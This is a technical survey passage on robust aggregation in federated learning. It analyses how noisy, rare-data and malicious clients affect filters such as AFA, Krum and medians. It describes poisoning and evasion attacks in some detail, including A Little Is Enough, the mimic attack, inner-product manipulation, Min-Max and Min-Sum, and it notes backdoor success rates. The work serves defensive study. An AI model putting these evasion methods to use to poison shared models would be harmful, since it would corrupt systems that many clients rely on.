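The experiments on faulty clients tested how filters respond to errors that the researchers chose. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, name hardware and software defects as causes of abnormal behaviour, but they tested reversed weights, added noise and training that deliberately increases the error. Xu and colleagues also generated their faults artificially, and Muñoz-González and colleagues simulated faults with large random numbers. None of these studies recorded failures of phones, sensors or numerical software in a working system, so they cannot show how often clients send scaled, near-zero or invalid weights.

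Li and colleagues did test on naturally uneven data. Each client held the handwriting of one of 3,500 people, which the model learned to recognise, and 30% of the 20 clients in each round were abnormal. The server used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, trained beforehand on client models the server had collected. The server left out clients whose weights the autoencoder reconstructed worse than average. Accuracy was then almost the same as with plain averaging and no abnormal clients.

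This approach doesn't depend on an average that a faulty client can dominate, but it needs earlier models that are mostly good. To save computation, Li and colleagues gave the autoencoder only 3,000 weights from one layer, so it would miss a device that corrupted a different layer, including one that sent a single invalid weight there.

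## Clients whose data are noisy or differ from the rest

The AFA paper's category of noisy clients includes those with corrupted inputs (blurred pictures with correct labels), those with wrong labels on good pictures, and those with correct but rare data, such as a hospital with an unusual scanner. These kinds of data change an update in different ways, and excluding the client does not always help.

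### What each kind of data does to an update

A simple example of the differences is a classifier that has one weight per input and outputs a probability $p$ that the answer is "yes". A training step on an example with inputs $x$ and label $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) changes the weights in proportion to $(y-p)\,x$, and the client's update is the average of these changes over its examples.

At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 for every example, so a wrong label exactly reverses that example's contribution. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average update is $1-2\eta$ times the clean one. With 20% wrong labels, the update is 60% as long but points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity looks normal. With 80% wrong labels, it points in the opposite direction.

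Wrong labels stand out more once the model has learned the task. If the model is 99% sure of the right answer, a correct label moves the weights by 0.01 and a wrong one by −0.99. If 20% of a client's labels are wrong, the average movement is −0.19, so the client's update is 19 times as long as a clean client's and points the opposite way (own calculation).

Augello, De Paola and Lo Re (2026), in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, observed a similar pattern when they compared honest clients, noisy clients and attackers who flipped every label. When 20% of their labels were wrong, the noisy clients were almost indistinguishable from the honest ones, though slightly closer to the attackers. At 80%, they were far from the honest clients but still distinct from the attackers.

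Labelling errors in real data often follow a pattern. *FedNDA* (Kieu, Fonbonne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are equally likely for every example from errors that depend on the class, as when a labeller confuses two classes, and errors that depend on the example, as when an example is hard to label. Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out, because they keep pushing the model towards the same wrong answer.

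Random noise in the inputs changes an update less, because noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the label largely cancels over many examples. In a linear model trained on squared error, noise with variance $s^2$ in each input also raises the expected error by $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. This penalizes large weights, which is a standard way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A systematic input error is worse. For example, inverting pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 turns $x$ into $-x$, which reverses the first training step.

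A client with a class that no other client has mainly changes the weights that recognise that class. Nothing in the other clients' data would strengthen those weights, so this client's update may be roughly at right angles to the others'.

| Data | Direction of the update | Length | Effect of leaving the client out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the inputs | Nearly unchanged | About normal | Small either way |
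| Systematic input error | Can reverse | About normal | Usually helps |
| Some random wrong labels | Normal early, can reverse late | Shorter early, longer late | Small early, may help late |
| Mostly wrong labels | Reversed | Depends on the stage of training | Helps |
| Correct but rare | Up to a right angle or more | Normal or longer | Loses information |

### When noisy clients do no harm

Kieu and colleagues measured how noisy labels affect plain averaging. Of the 20 clients, 8 had between 30% and 50% of their labels wrong, or about 16% of all labels (own arithmetic). On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.3% without noisy clients and 79.7% with them. On a set of brain scans with five types of bleeding, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 60.5%.

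The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the errors cancelling out. With ten equally common classes and 40% random errors, a noisy client's first update keeps 56% of its clean length. The average over all 20 clients keeps 82% and still points in the right direction (own arithmetic), so training is slower at first but not misdirected. The study does not establish why the brain scans were more sensitive. The errors may have cancelled less well there. Kieu and colleagues also took the brain-scan figures for plain averaging from earlier papers rather than running the method themselves.

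In its own test on CIFAR-10, AFA left most clients with noisy images unblocked and the error did not rise, which is also consistent with the noise being harmless. Missing a noisy client is therefore a failure only if its data damage the model.

### One honest client at a right angle

Suppose nine clients send the update (1, 0), and an honest client whose data include a class no other client has sends (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1). The unusual client's cosine similarity to this average is 0.11, and the others' is 0.99. AFA's cut-off here is 0.46, so the server removes the unusual client, and the new average of (1, 0) contains nothing about its class. An attacker who sent (0, 1) would get the same score and also be removed. If the server removes the honest client six rounds in a row, AFA blocks it permanently.

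AFA's first pass would remove the tenth client if its update differed from the others by any angle, however small, not only a right angle, because this pass can remove any minority when the other clients agree exactly.

Better tuning cannot solve this. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that an unusual update may come from an attacker or from a client with valuable specialised data, and the server cannot tell which. This limits every method, because the same ten updates can arise from different honest averages. Suppose the server must tolerate one bad client among the ten. If the client that sent (0, 1) is the attacker, the honest average is (1, 0). If that client is honest and one of the other nine is an attacker who copied its neighbours, the honest average is (8/9, 1/9).

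Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the same relative error as Chen and colleagues. With $f$ bad clients among $n$, a method $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over that set. The limit given earlier, for a correct estimate of the number of bad clients, means that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$, or 1/8 for one bad client out of ten.

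The example reaches this limit exactly. If the nine matching clients are the honest ones, their updates are identical, so the method must return (1, 0). If the unusual client is honest, that answer has a squared error of 2/81, while the honest clients' mean squared distance from their own average is 16/81, which gives a ratio of 1/8 (own arithmetic). Any method with this guarantee must therefore ignore the unusual client when the other nine agree.

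When good clients' data differ, bad clients can cause an error that more training does not remove. Karimireddy and colleagues considered a share $\delta$ of bad clients, and good clients whose gradients (the directions in which their losses rise fastest) have a mean squared distance of at most $\zeta^2$ from their average. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee that the squared length of the final gradient falls below a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$, though it would be zero at an optimum.

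The limit disappears if the differences between clients shrink as the model improves:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal G} \lVert \nabla f_j - \nabla f\rVert^2 \le B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of good clients, $\nabla f_j$ the gradient of client $j$ and $\nabla f$ the average gradient. This can hold when the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues then proved convergence if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation method. Even with $c = 1$ and 10% bad clients, $B^2$ must be below 0.17. For the ten clients in the example, all of them honest, it would have to be at least 0.22 (own arithmetic).

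### What filtering costs when everybody is honest

If honest clients' scores follow a bell curve, AFA discards 2.3% of their updates in the first pass and about 3% in total after the later passes. If these discards fell on clients at random, each client would have about three updates discarded in 100 rounds and end with a trust score of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a client that never had one discarded (own arithmetic).

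The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, because a full model's cosine falls short of 1 by an amount that behaves like a squared distance. If clients differ along two main directions, with the same bell curve along each, those squared distances follow an exponential distribution, which gives the scores a long lower tail. The first pass would then discard 6.8% of the honest clients, and all passes together would discard about 10% (own calculation, holding the scores fixed between passes).

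Methods without an explicit cut-off have the same weakness. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. Each digit class had only a fraction of the previous one's images, and the clients held different classes. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) to 82.6%, and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. All three reached about 98% or more when every client had the same mixture of classes. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the lower figures correspond to learning only the two or three most common classes.

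Centred clipping, which shortens unusual updates without discarding any, kept its 98.8%, but it depends on a well-chosen clipping radius.

Overall accuracy does not show which clients the model serves badly. If ten classes are equally common and the model never learns one of them, accuracy falls by ten percentage points, but a hospital whose patients all belong to that class would get only wrong answers (own arithmetic). The studies discussed here report their main results for whole test sets, so the missing classes in the MNIST test are the closest available measure of what minority clients lose. Dang and colleagues recommend also reporting the gaps between individual clients.

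Clients' data can also differ without any such loss. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, trained a model on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwritten letters and digits. Without attackers, plain averaging and six robust methods all reached between 87.6% and 88.3%. The clients differed in handwriting but wrote the same characters, so ignoring some clients did not remove a class. Zhang and colleagues note that existing defences mainly address unequal class mixtures and amounts of data, while differences in inputs and data quality have received less attention.

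### The mimic attack

An attacker can exploit a defense that excludes unusual clients, even without sending a harmful update. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the mimic attack, in which all bad clients copy one good client's update, making that client's data appear more common than they are.

Suppose eight honest clients hold two kinds of data. Four send (1, 0) and four send (0, 1), so all of them score 0.71 and AFA keeps them all. If two attackers join and also send (1, 0), the average becomes (0.6, 0.4). The six clients sending (1, 0) then score 0.83 and the other four score 0.55. The cut-off is 0.56, so the server removes four honest clients and keeps both attackers. The result is (1, 0) instead of the correct (0.5, 0.5). Plain averaging would have returned (0.6, 0.4), which is much closer (own arithmetic).

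Karimireddy and colleagues tested the mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest client's update, on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. When the clients held different digits, test accuracy was 37.3% with Krum, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 92.7% with plain averaging. When all clients held the same mix of digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with every method tested.

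The damage from mimicry depends on which client the attackers copy. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a version in which they copy an honest outlier surrounded by other honest updates, so that more extreme outliers look more suspicious than the copies. In its experiments, mimicry was often the most damaging of five attacks, even against the repairs described below. Allouah and colleagues found mimicry fairly weak against most methods in their MNIST tests.

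The server could look for exact duplicates, but adding a little noise would hide them. An attacker with suitable data could also train honestly on examples of the over-represented kind instead of copying.

### Averaging small groups before filtering

As a fix, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which makes the updates more alike before the server evaluates them. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies its usual robust method to the averages.

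In the simplest example, there is an odd number of clients, and about half hold the value 1 and the rest −1. The true mean is almost 0, but the median is 1 or −1. If the server first averages random pairs of clients, about half of the pairs average to 0, a quarter to 1 and a quarter to −1. The median of these averages is 0, which is very close to the true mean.

The next table gives their MNIST results with different data on each client, using groups of two. The tests without attackers and the tests with mimicry used different splits of the data, so only figures for the same test are comparable.

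| Method | No attack (%) | No attack, bucketing (%) | Mimic (%) | Mimic, bucketing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing averages clients' contributions in random groups of $s$. This reduces the variance between good contributions by a factor of $s$, but it can also multiply the share of bad ones by $s$, because one bad client corrupts its whole group's average. With three bad clients out of ten and groups of two, the bad clients land in three different groups in two rounds out of three on average. In those rounds, three of the five averages are bad, so they outnumber the good ones (own arithmetic).

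Grouping helps most when many clients differ, as when each holds its own class. It does little for a single unusual client among nine that agree. In the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unusual client's pair averages (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.78, compared with 0.11 for that client alone. The other four pairs still agree exactly, so AFA removes the unusual client's pair and loses an ordinary client's update too (own arithmetic).

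### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues replace random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. If the server expects $f$ bad clients among $n$, it replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust method to these averages. The computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does.

They tested both repairs on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them bad. To make the data uneven, they drew each client's share of the examples from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how unequal the shares are. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives each client examples from mostly a few classes. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

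| Method | Alone (%) | With bucketing (%) | With neighbour mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing was clearly better than bucketing here, and bucketing made the geometric median's worst case worse. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to bucketing's random grouping, which works well on average but can produce unfavourable groups. The figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

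They also proved that mixing changes a method's constant $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

This formula has the best possible order of growth when few clients are bad, but with four bad clients among 17 it gives $2.46(\kappa+1)$, which is always larger than $\kappa$. It can guarantee an improvement only if fewer than one client in nine is bad (own arithmetic), so only the experiments support mixing when the share of bad clients is higher.

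Mixing protects the model from attackers, but it also weakens the influence of unusual clients. In the example with nine matching clients and $f = 1$, mixing changes the unusual client's update from (0, 1) to (8/9, 1/9). Even if the server then keeps every update, the average is (0.989, 0.011), so the client's direction has one ninth of the influence it would have under plain averaging (own arithmetic).

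#### Penalising updates that are too similar

Ergisi and colleagues found that neighbour mixing could fail when CIFAR-10 was divided just as unevenly. With three attackers among ten clients, five methods with neighbour mixing fell to between 10% and 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, under an attack that stays within the spread of honest clients' updates.

Their own method, PRODIGY, multiplies two scores. One is high if a client is close to other clients, leaving out its nearest $f-1$ neighbours and its farthest $f$. The other is high if the client's closest neighbours differ from one another, which penalises colluding attackers, who often send nearly identical updates. The server discards the $f$ clients with the lowest products and weights the remaining clients by their products. PRODIGY kept between 50% and 66% accuracy under the same attack. Without attackers, its accuracy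 was 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging when each client took ten training steps per round.

Ergisi and colleagues did not test the mimic attack. By their formula, $f$ exact copies of an honest client's update would score zero, but so would the original, and the server would discard the honest client along with the copies.

Reversed updates were the hardest attack for PRODIGY. When clients took ten steps per round and sent a running average of their recent updates, plain averaging reached 64.0% accuracy against three attackers that reversed their updates, compared with 46.7% for PRODIGY and between 39.6% and 61.9% for the methods with mixing. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that the defences sometimes treated malicious updates as honest. In one round, an honest client's update was closer to a reversed update than to another honest client's update. With data this uneven,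 filtering by distance can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop.

### Telling noisy clients from unusual ones

Because the update alone is ambiguous, some methods collect more information from clients. In FedNDA, the server first runs 10 to 15 rounds of plain averaging, after which wrong labels should produce visibly high losses. Each client then reports its average loss on each class, and the server fits two bell-shaped clusters to these lists of losses. It treats the tighter cluster as clean because clients with correct labels tend to have similar losses.

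A client in the other cluster gets a noisiness score $R$ between 0 and 1, based on how far its losses fall from the clean clients' average. Its weight in the aggregate is $e^{-R}$, compared with 1 for a clean client. Even the noisiest client therefore keeps about 37% of a clean client's weight (own arithmetic).

On CIFAR-10, this identified the noisy clients without error when they made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of all clients. Detection accounted for less of FedNDA's accuracy than this result suggests. With noisy clients, FedNDA reached 84.4% and plain averaging 79.7%, but FedNDA's lead was even larger without noisy clients, because it also changes how clients train. The brain scans are better evidence that detection helps. FedLA, another method in the comparison, almost matched FedNDA without noisy clients (73.6% against 73.8%), but with them it fell to 66.6%, while FedNDA reached 71.2%.

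The tests included no client with a class that no other client had. Each client had each class with a probability of 0.9, and the classes were only mildly uneven. A client with a unique class would report a high loss on it because the global model has never learned it, so FedNDA could easily mistake correct labels for wrong ones. FedNDA also trains suspected clients mainly to agree with the global model's predictions, which would suppress the new class further.

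Augello and colleagues also try to separate noisy clients from attackers. Their system, Fed-RoSeC, computes a distance between every pair of clients from the length and angle of their differences, then groups clients with similar distances. Noisy clients should fall between the honest ones and the attackers. The server decides which end is honest by checking how heavy the tails of the distance distribution are, assuming that honest clients vary more than attackers who all flip their labels. Results were much worse at high noise when the server always treated the same end as honest.

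The server then retrains the model on the clients it considers honest. Each of the other clients uses that model to find examples with unusually high loss, relabels the clearest cases and rejoins if its data now look clean. At the end, clients that still look bad replace all their labels with the model's predictions.

The experiment divided 78,137 Android apps, each described by 200 features, among 100 clients. The model was trained on apps from before 2016 and tested on later ones. Fed-RoSeC reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10% in each of three representative cases, including one in which 70% of clients were attackers and 76% of all labels were wrong. FedCorr, an earlier label-correction method, increased the share of wrong labels once about half were wrong. At low noise, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

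These results assume a narrow type of attacker that flips every label but cannot alter the weights it sends. The repair also requires attackers to run the relabelling program honestly. The method could also harm an honest client whose data include a new family of malware. If the server groups this client with the suspicious ones, its correct labels will probably produce high losses, and the last step would replace them with the global model's incorrect labels.

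## Stealthy attackers who stay within the normal spread

Honest clients send different updates because they train on different data, and an attacker can hide a harmful shift within that variation. The shift in any one round is small, but several attackers can push the model in the same direction over many rounds.

Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious, and honest updates vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1. Each attacker sends an update one standard deviation from the honest mean, and about a third of honest clients lie at least that far out. The attackers move the average by 0.2 per round, or 20 over 100 rounds. The average of the 40 honest clients has a random error of about 0.16 per round, but its sign keeps changing, so the errors add up to only about 1.6 over 100 rounds (own arithmetic).

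In real training, honest updates counteract the drift. If the loss along this direction is $\mu x^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best value, they pull the model back in proportion to $\mu x$. The drift stops when this pull equals the attackers' push, at $x = 0.2/\mu$. This distance is 0.2 if the loss is steep ($\mu = 1$), but 20 if it is nearly flat ($\mu = 0.01$, own arithmetic).

### Four attacks and the limit each one obeys

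The best-known stealth attacks share one form. All attackers send the same vector,

$$m = \bar u + \gamma p,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the honest updates that the attackers know or can estimate, $p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the size of the shift. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the first two attacks below in this way. The four attacks differ mainly in how they limit $\gamma$.

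#### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack on methods that use the median of each weight. Some papers call the attack ALIE or LIE. The attackers shift every weight by $z$ standard deviations, with $z$ small enough that some honest clients lie further out in the same direction. If those honest clients and the attackers together form a majority, the attackers' value becomes the median.

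With $n$ clients, $b$ of them bad, the attackers need

$$h = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - b$$

honest clients beyond their own value. If honest weights follow a bell curve, the largest suitable $z$ satisfies

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-b-h}{n-b},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve below $z$. For 50 clients with ten attackers, $h$ is 16, the fraction is 24/40, and $z$ is about 0.25. The preprint uses $(n-h)/n$ instead, which gives 0.47, but that fraction counts the attackers among the clients who might lie further out, so it is too high (own arithmetic).

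At $z = 0.25$, the ten attackers move a plain average by 0.05 standard deviations per round. Over 100 rounds, this adds up to 5 standard deviations, still about three times the honest clients' random error (own arithmetic).

The attack also works against methods that measure distance. An honest client's update deviates from the mean across all its weights, so with $d$ weights it typically lies $\sqrt d$ standard deviations away. An attacker's update that shifts every weight by 0.25 standard deviations lies only a quarter as far away (own arithmetic). Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so it may well select the attacker's.

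Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%. Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, the trimmed mean 45%, and Bulyan, which combines the two, 52%. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because it dilutes the attackers' shift with all the honest updates. The shift in these tests was larger than the formula allows. For that many attackers, even the preprint's version gives less than 0.5 standard deviations (own arithmetic).

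The attackers do not need to see honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation by first training honestly on their own data. They can also hide a backdoor within the same limits. With a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations and 24% attackers, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than 80% of images carrying the hidden pattern under all three defences, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging. Averaging is not reliably safer, since the backdoor worked every time against it in an MNIST run with a larger shift.

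#### Inner-product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that many robust methods guarantee only that their result is within some distance of the honest mean. To reduce the loss, the result must also point roughly the right way, so its inner product with the true gradient (the numerator of their cosine similarity) must not be negative. When the honest mean is short, as it is late in training, a vector can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction.

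Their smallest example uses three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction. The median is harmful even though, as the theory guarantees, it lies within the honest range.

Against Krum, the attackers all send $-\varepsilon\bar u$, a small negative multiple of the honest mean. This vector is so short that it lies close to many honest updates, and the distance between the attackers' identical copies is zero. Xie and colleagues proved that Krum then selects the reversed vector under certain conditions, including that there are enough honest clients (more than 884 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, own arithmetic). In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack broke Krum with only 25 clients, 11 of them attackers.

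A small $\varepsilon$ does much less damage if the server takes a plain average. If 20% of clients send $-0.1\bar u$, the average is $0.78\bar u$, so training slows by about a fifth. The attackers would need $\varepsilon$ above 4 to reverse the average, and updates that long are easier to notice (own arithmetic).

#### Min-Max and Min-Sum

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) argues that A Little Is Enough leaves much of the honest spread unused. It proposes two attacks that push $\gamma$ as high as a limit on distance allows, and neither requires knowledge of the server's defence.

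In Min-Max, the malicious update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert m-u_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert .$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert m-u_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2 .$$

For any vector $m$, the sum on the left of the second condition equals $n\lVert m-\bar u\rVert^2$ plus a term that does not depend on $m$, where $n$ now counts the honest updates. Min-Sum therefore lets the attackers go exactly as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update (own derivation).

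Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter limit, but that depends on how the honest clients differ. If their updates form two opposing groups, an attacker moving at right angles to both can go 1.7 times as far from the mean under Min-Max as under Min-Sum. If their deviations from the mean are equally long and roughly at right angles, the two limits nearly coincide (own arithmetic).

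### How a stealthy attacker scores in AFA's test

The ten-client example from the discussion of faulty clients, enlarged to 50 clients, shows why these attacks are hard for AFA to detect. The 40 honest updates have norm 1 and a pairwise cosine of 0.36. The ten attackers either shift their updates at right angles to the honest mean or reverse it. The server compares updates rather than full models. Because of masking, when 20% of clients are bad, the first pass removes them only if their score lies at least 3.9 standard deviations from the honest clients' mean score. The last column gives the largest standard deviation of honest scores at which the first pass still removes the attackers (own arithmetic).

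| Attackers send | Attackers' score | Honest score | Removed if honest scores vary by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean plus 0.25 standard deviations | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Honest mean plus 1 standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Honest mean times −0.1 | −1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

In the first two rows the attackers score higher than the honest clients, because their updates contain the honest mean without any single client's random error. AFA then searches the high scores and can remove the attackers for being too close to the average. The larger shift does more damage and is also harder to catch, because it brings the attackers' score closer to the honest scores.

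The reversed updates are easy to find here, but not if the server compares full models, as in the original AFA paper. With a global model of norm 10 and honest updates that vary in length by 10%, the short reversed updates lie closer to the average than the honest ones. The attackers score about 2.5 standard deviations above the honest clients, and AFA keeps them because removal requires 3.9 (own arithmetic).

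### The 2021 tests of AFA

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested AFA and six other defences with 20% attackers. In addition to Min-Max and Min-Sum, they designed an attack for each defence. The attack on AFA uses AFA's filter to search for the largest shift at which the server keeps all the attackers. It works even though it makes the simplifying assumption that all clients have equal trust scores.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 50 clients with 1,000 images each, and the MNIST experiments used 100 clients with 600 each. Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, was divided among 80 clients. FEMNIST had 3,400 clients, and the server picked 60 per round. The table gives AFA's accuracy without an attack and the percentage points it lost when the attackers could see the honest updates.

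| Data | No attack (%) | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Purchase | 91.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 66.8 | 5.9 | 31.5 | 16.9 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 73.2 | 10.6 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 42.3 |
| FEMNIST | 84.6 | 7.4 | 74.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 |

AlexNet and VGG-11 are image-recognition networks. Accuracy here means the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

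#### Why the losses differ so much

The spread of honest updates explains most of the pattern. If two honest updates typically have cosine $c$, a client's own deviation is $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ times as long as the part that all clients share. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers, and each shifts its update against the shared part by as much as an honest client deviates. They cancel 7% of the progress in each round when $c = 0.9$, and 27% when $c = 0.36$. Once $c$ falls below about 0.04, they can reverse the average update while staying as close to the honest mean as an ordinary client (own arithmetic).

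MNIST is an easy task on which clients soon agree, so an attacker who must look normal can do little damage. Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's weights by half a standard deviation in every round. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, and they explained the smaller drop on MNIST in the same way. In FEMNIST, people's handwriting and the number of examples per person both vary, so attackers can deviate much further and still look normal. As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distributed the MNIST and Purchase data less evenly across clients, every attack they tried against Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median became more damaging.

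The attacks also differ in how much of the spread they use. All of them can shift further when honest clients disagree more, but A Little Is Enough always shifts by a fixed small multiple of the honest standard deviation, and that multiple depends only on the numbers of clients. Min-Max and the tailored attack search for the largest shift that their limits allow. The damage also depends on the direction of the shift. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, a shift proportional to each weight's standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while shifts directly against the honest mean or its signs lowered it by 14.2 and 16.3 points.

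On FEMNIST, AFA lost 77.0 points under the tailored attacks, while two simpler methods, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, lost 24.3 and 30.2. This is probably because AFA averages the updates it keeps without limiting their size, so one wrong decision lets in the whole malicious shift, whereas the other two methods limit how much any client can change each weight. On MNIST, however, AFA lost less than any other defence in the comparison.

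#### What the attackers need to know

Keeping honest updates secret offers little protection. When the attackers could use only their own clients' data, the tailored attack still lowered AFA's accuracy by 46.8 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and by 75.3 on FEMNIST. Secrecy helped more with VGG-11, where it reduced the drop in accuracy from 42.3 points to 28.3.

Random selection of clients helped more against attackers who did not know the defence. When the server picked only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the Min-Max attack lowered AFA's accuracy with AlexNet by 3.8 points instead of 31.5. The attack tailored to AFA still lowered it by 41.4 points. The number of attackers varied from round to round, and in about 8% of rounds the server would pick no attackers (own arithmetic).

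The 2021 tests compared clients' gradients with the average gradient, whereas the original AFA paper compares full models, so the exact losses may differ for the original method. AFA's trust scores would not fix the problem in either version, because an attacker that passes every test gets a high score.

### Searching for the attackers' common direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC). It looks for the direction in which the updates vary most, on the assumption that a coordinated attack will produce that variation. In each round the server takes these steps:

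1. Pick a random subset of the weights, 10,000 in most of the experiments, to keep the computation affordable.
2. Subtract the average from each client's update.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation.
4. Give each client the score $\langle u_i-\bar u, v\rangle^2$, its squared distance from the average along $v$.
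5. Discard as many of the highest-scoring clients as there are expected attackers, and average the rest.

The server can repeat the steps with other subsets and keep only clients that pass every time.

DnC can find shifts that are too small to detect in any single weight. An attacker that shifts each of 10,000 weights by 0.25 standard deviations moves 25 standard deviations along one combined direction, because the small shifts add up. An honest client's errors are largely unrelated from weight to weight, so its update varies by only about one standard deviation along that direction (own arithmetic).

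Under the supporting theorem, the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the share of attackers. With 20% attackers, this means a distance of at least 5.5$\sigma$ (own calculation). Attackers can stay below this threshold, but it does not grow with the number of weights, whereas an honest client's typical distance from the honest mean does.

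In the experiments with evenly divided data, the most damaging attack on DnC was one that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed specifically against it. It lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and by 1.9 points on MNIST. The largest drops for AFA were 47.0 and 2.5 points.

On FEMNIST, DnC failed when the attackers could see the honest updates, and the Min-Sum attack reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. When the attackers had only their own data, DnC's largest loss was 12.7 points, compared with 75.3 for AFA. Resampling, a technique related to bucketing that is meant to make honest updates more alike, raised the largest loss in this setting to 79.1 points.

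DnC's assumption can fail when honest clients hold different data, because their disagreement may then be the largest source of variation. In the mimicry example from the previous section, six clients send (1, 0), two of them attackers, and four honest clients send (0, 1). A server that uses DnC and expects two attackers would discard two of the honest clients that sent (0, 1) and keep both attackers (own arithmetic). DnC also needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and it discards that many clients even when every client is honest.

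### Clipping and memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced centred clipping, described in the section on faulty clients. This method limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's aggregate. The server doesn't need to compare updates with each other, and it discards no clients.

Clipping limits the crudest attack to the effect of a stealthy one. If the clipping radius is one standard deviation of the honest updates, ten attackers out of 50 clients who send updates 1,000 standard deviations away still move the average by 0.2 standard deviations per round. Attackers who stay within the radius move it by the same amount, as in the opening example (own arithmetic). A smaller radius would restrict attackers further, but it would also shorten honest updates.

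Experiments confirm this weakness. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped significantly for every robust method they tried, including centred clipping.

#### Why the server must remember who sent what

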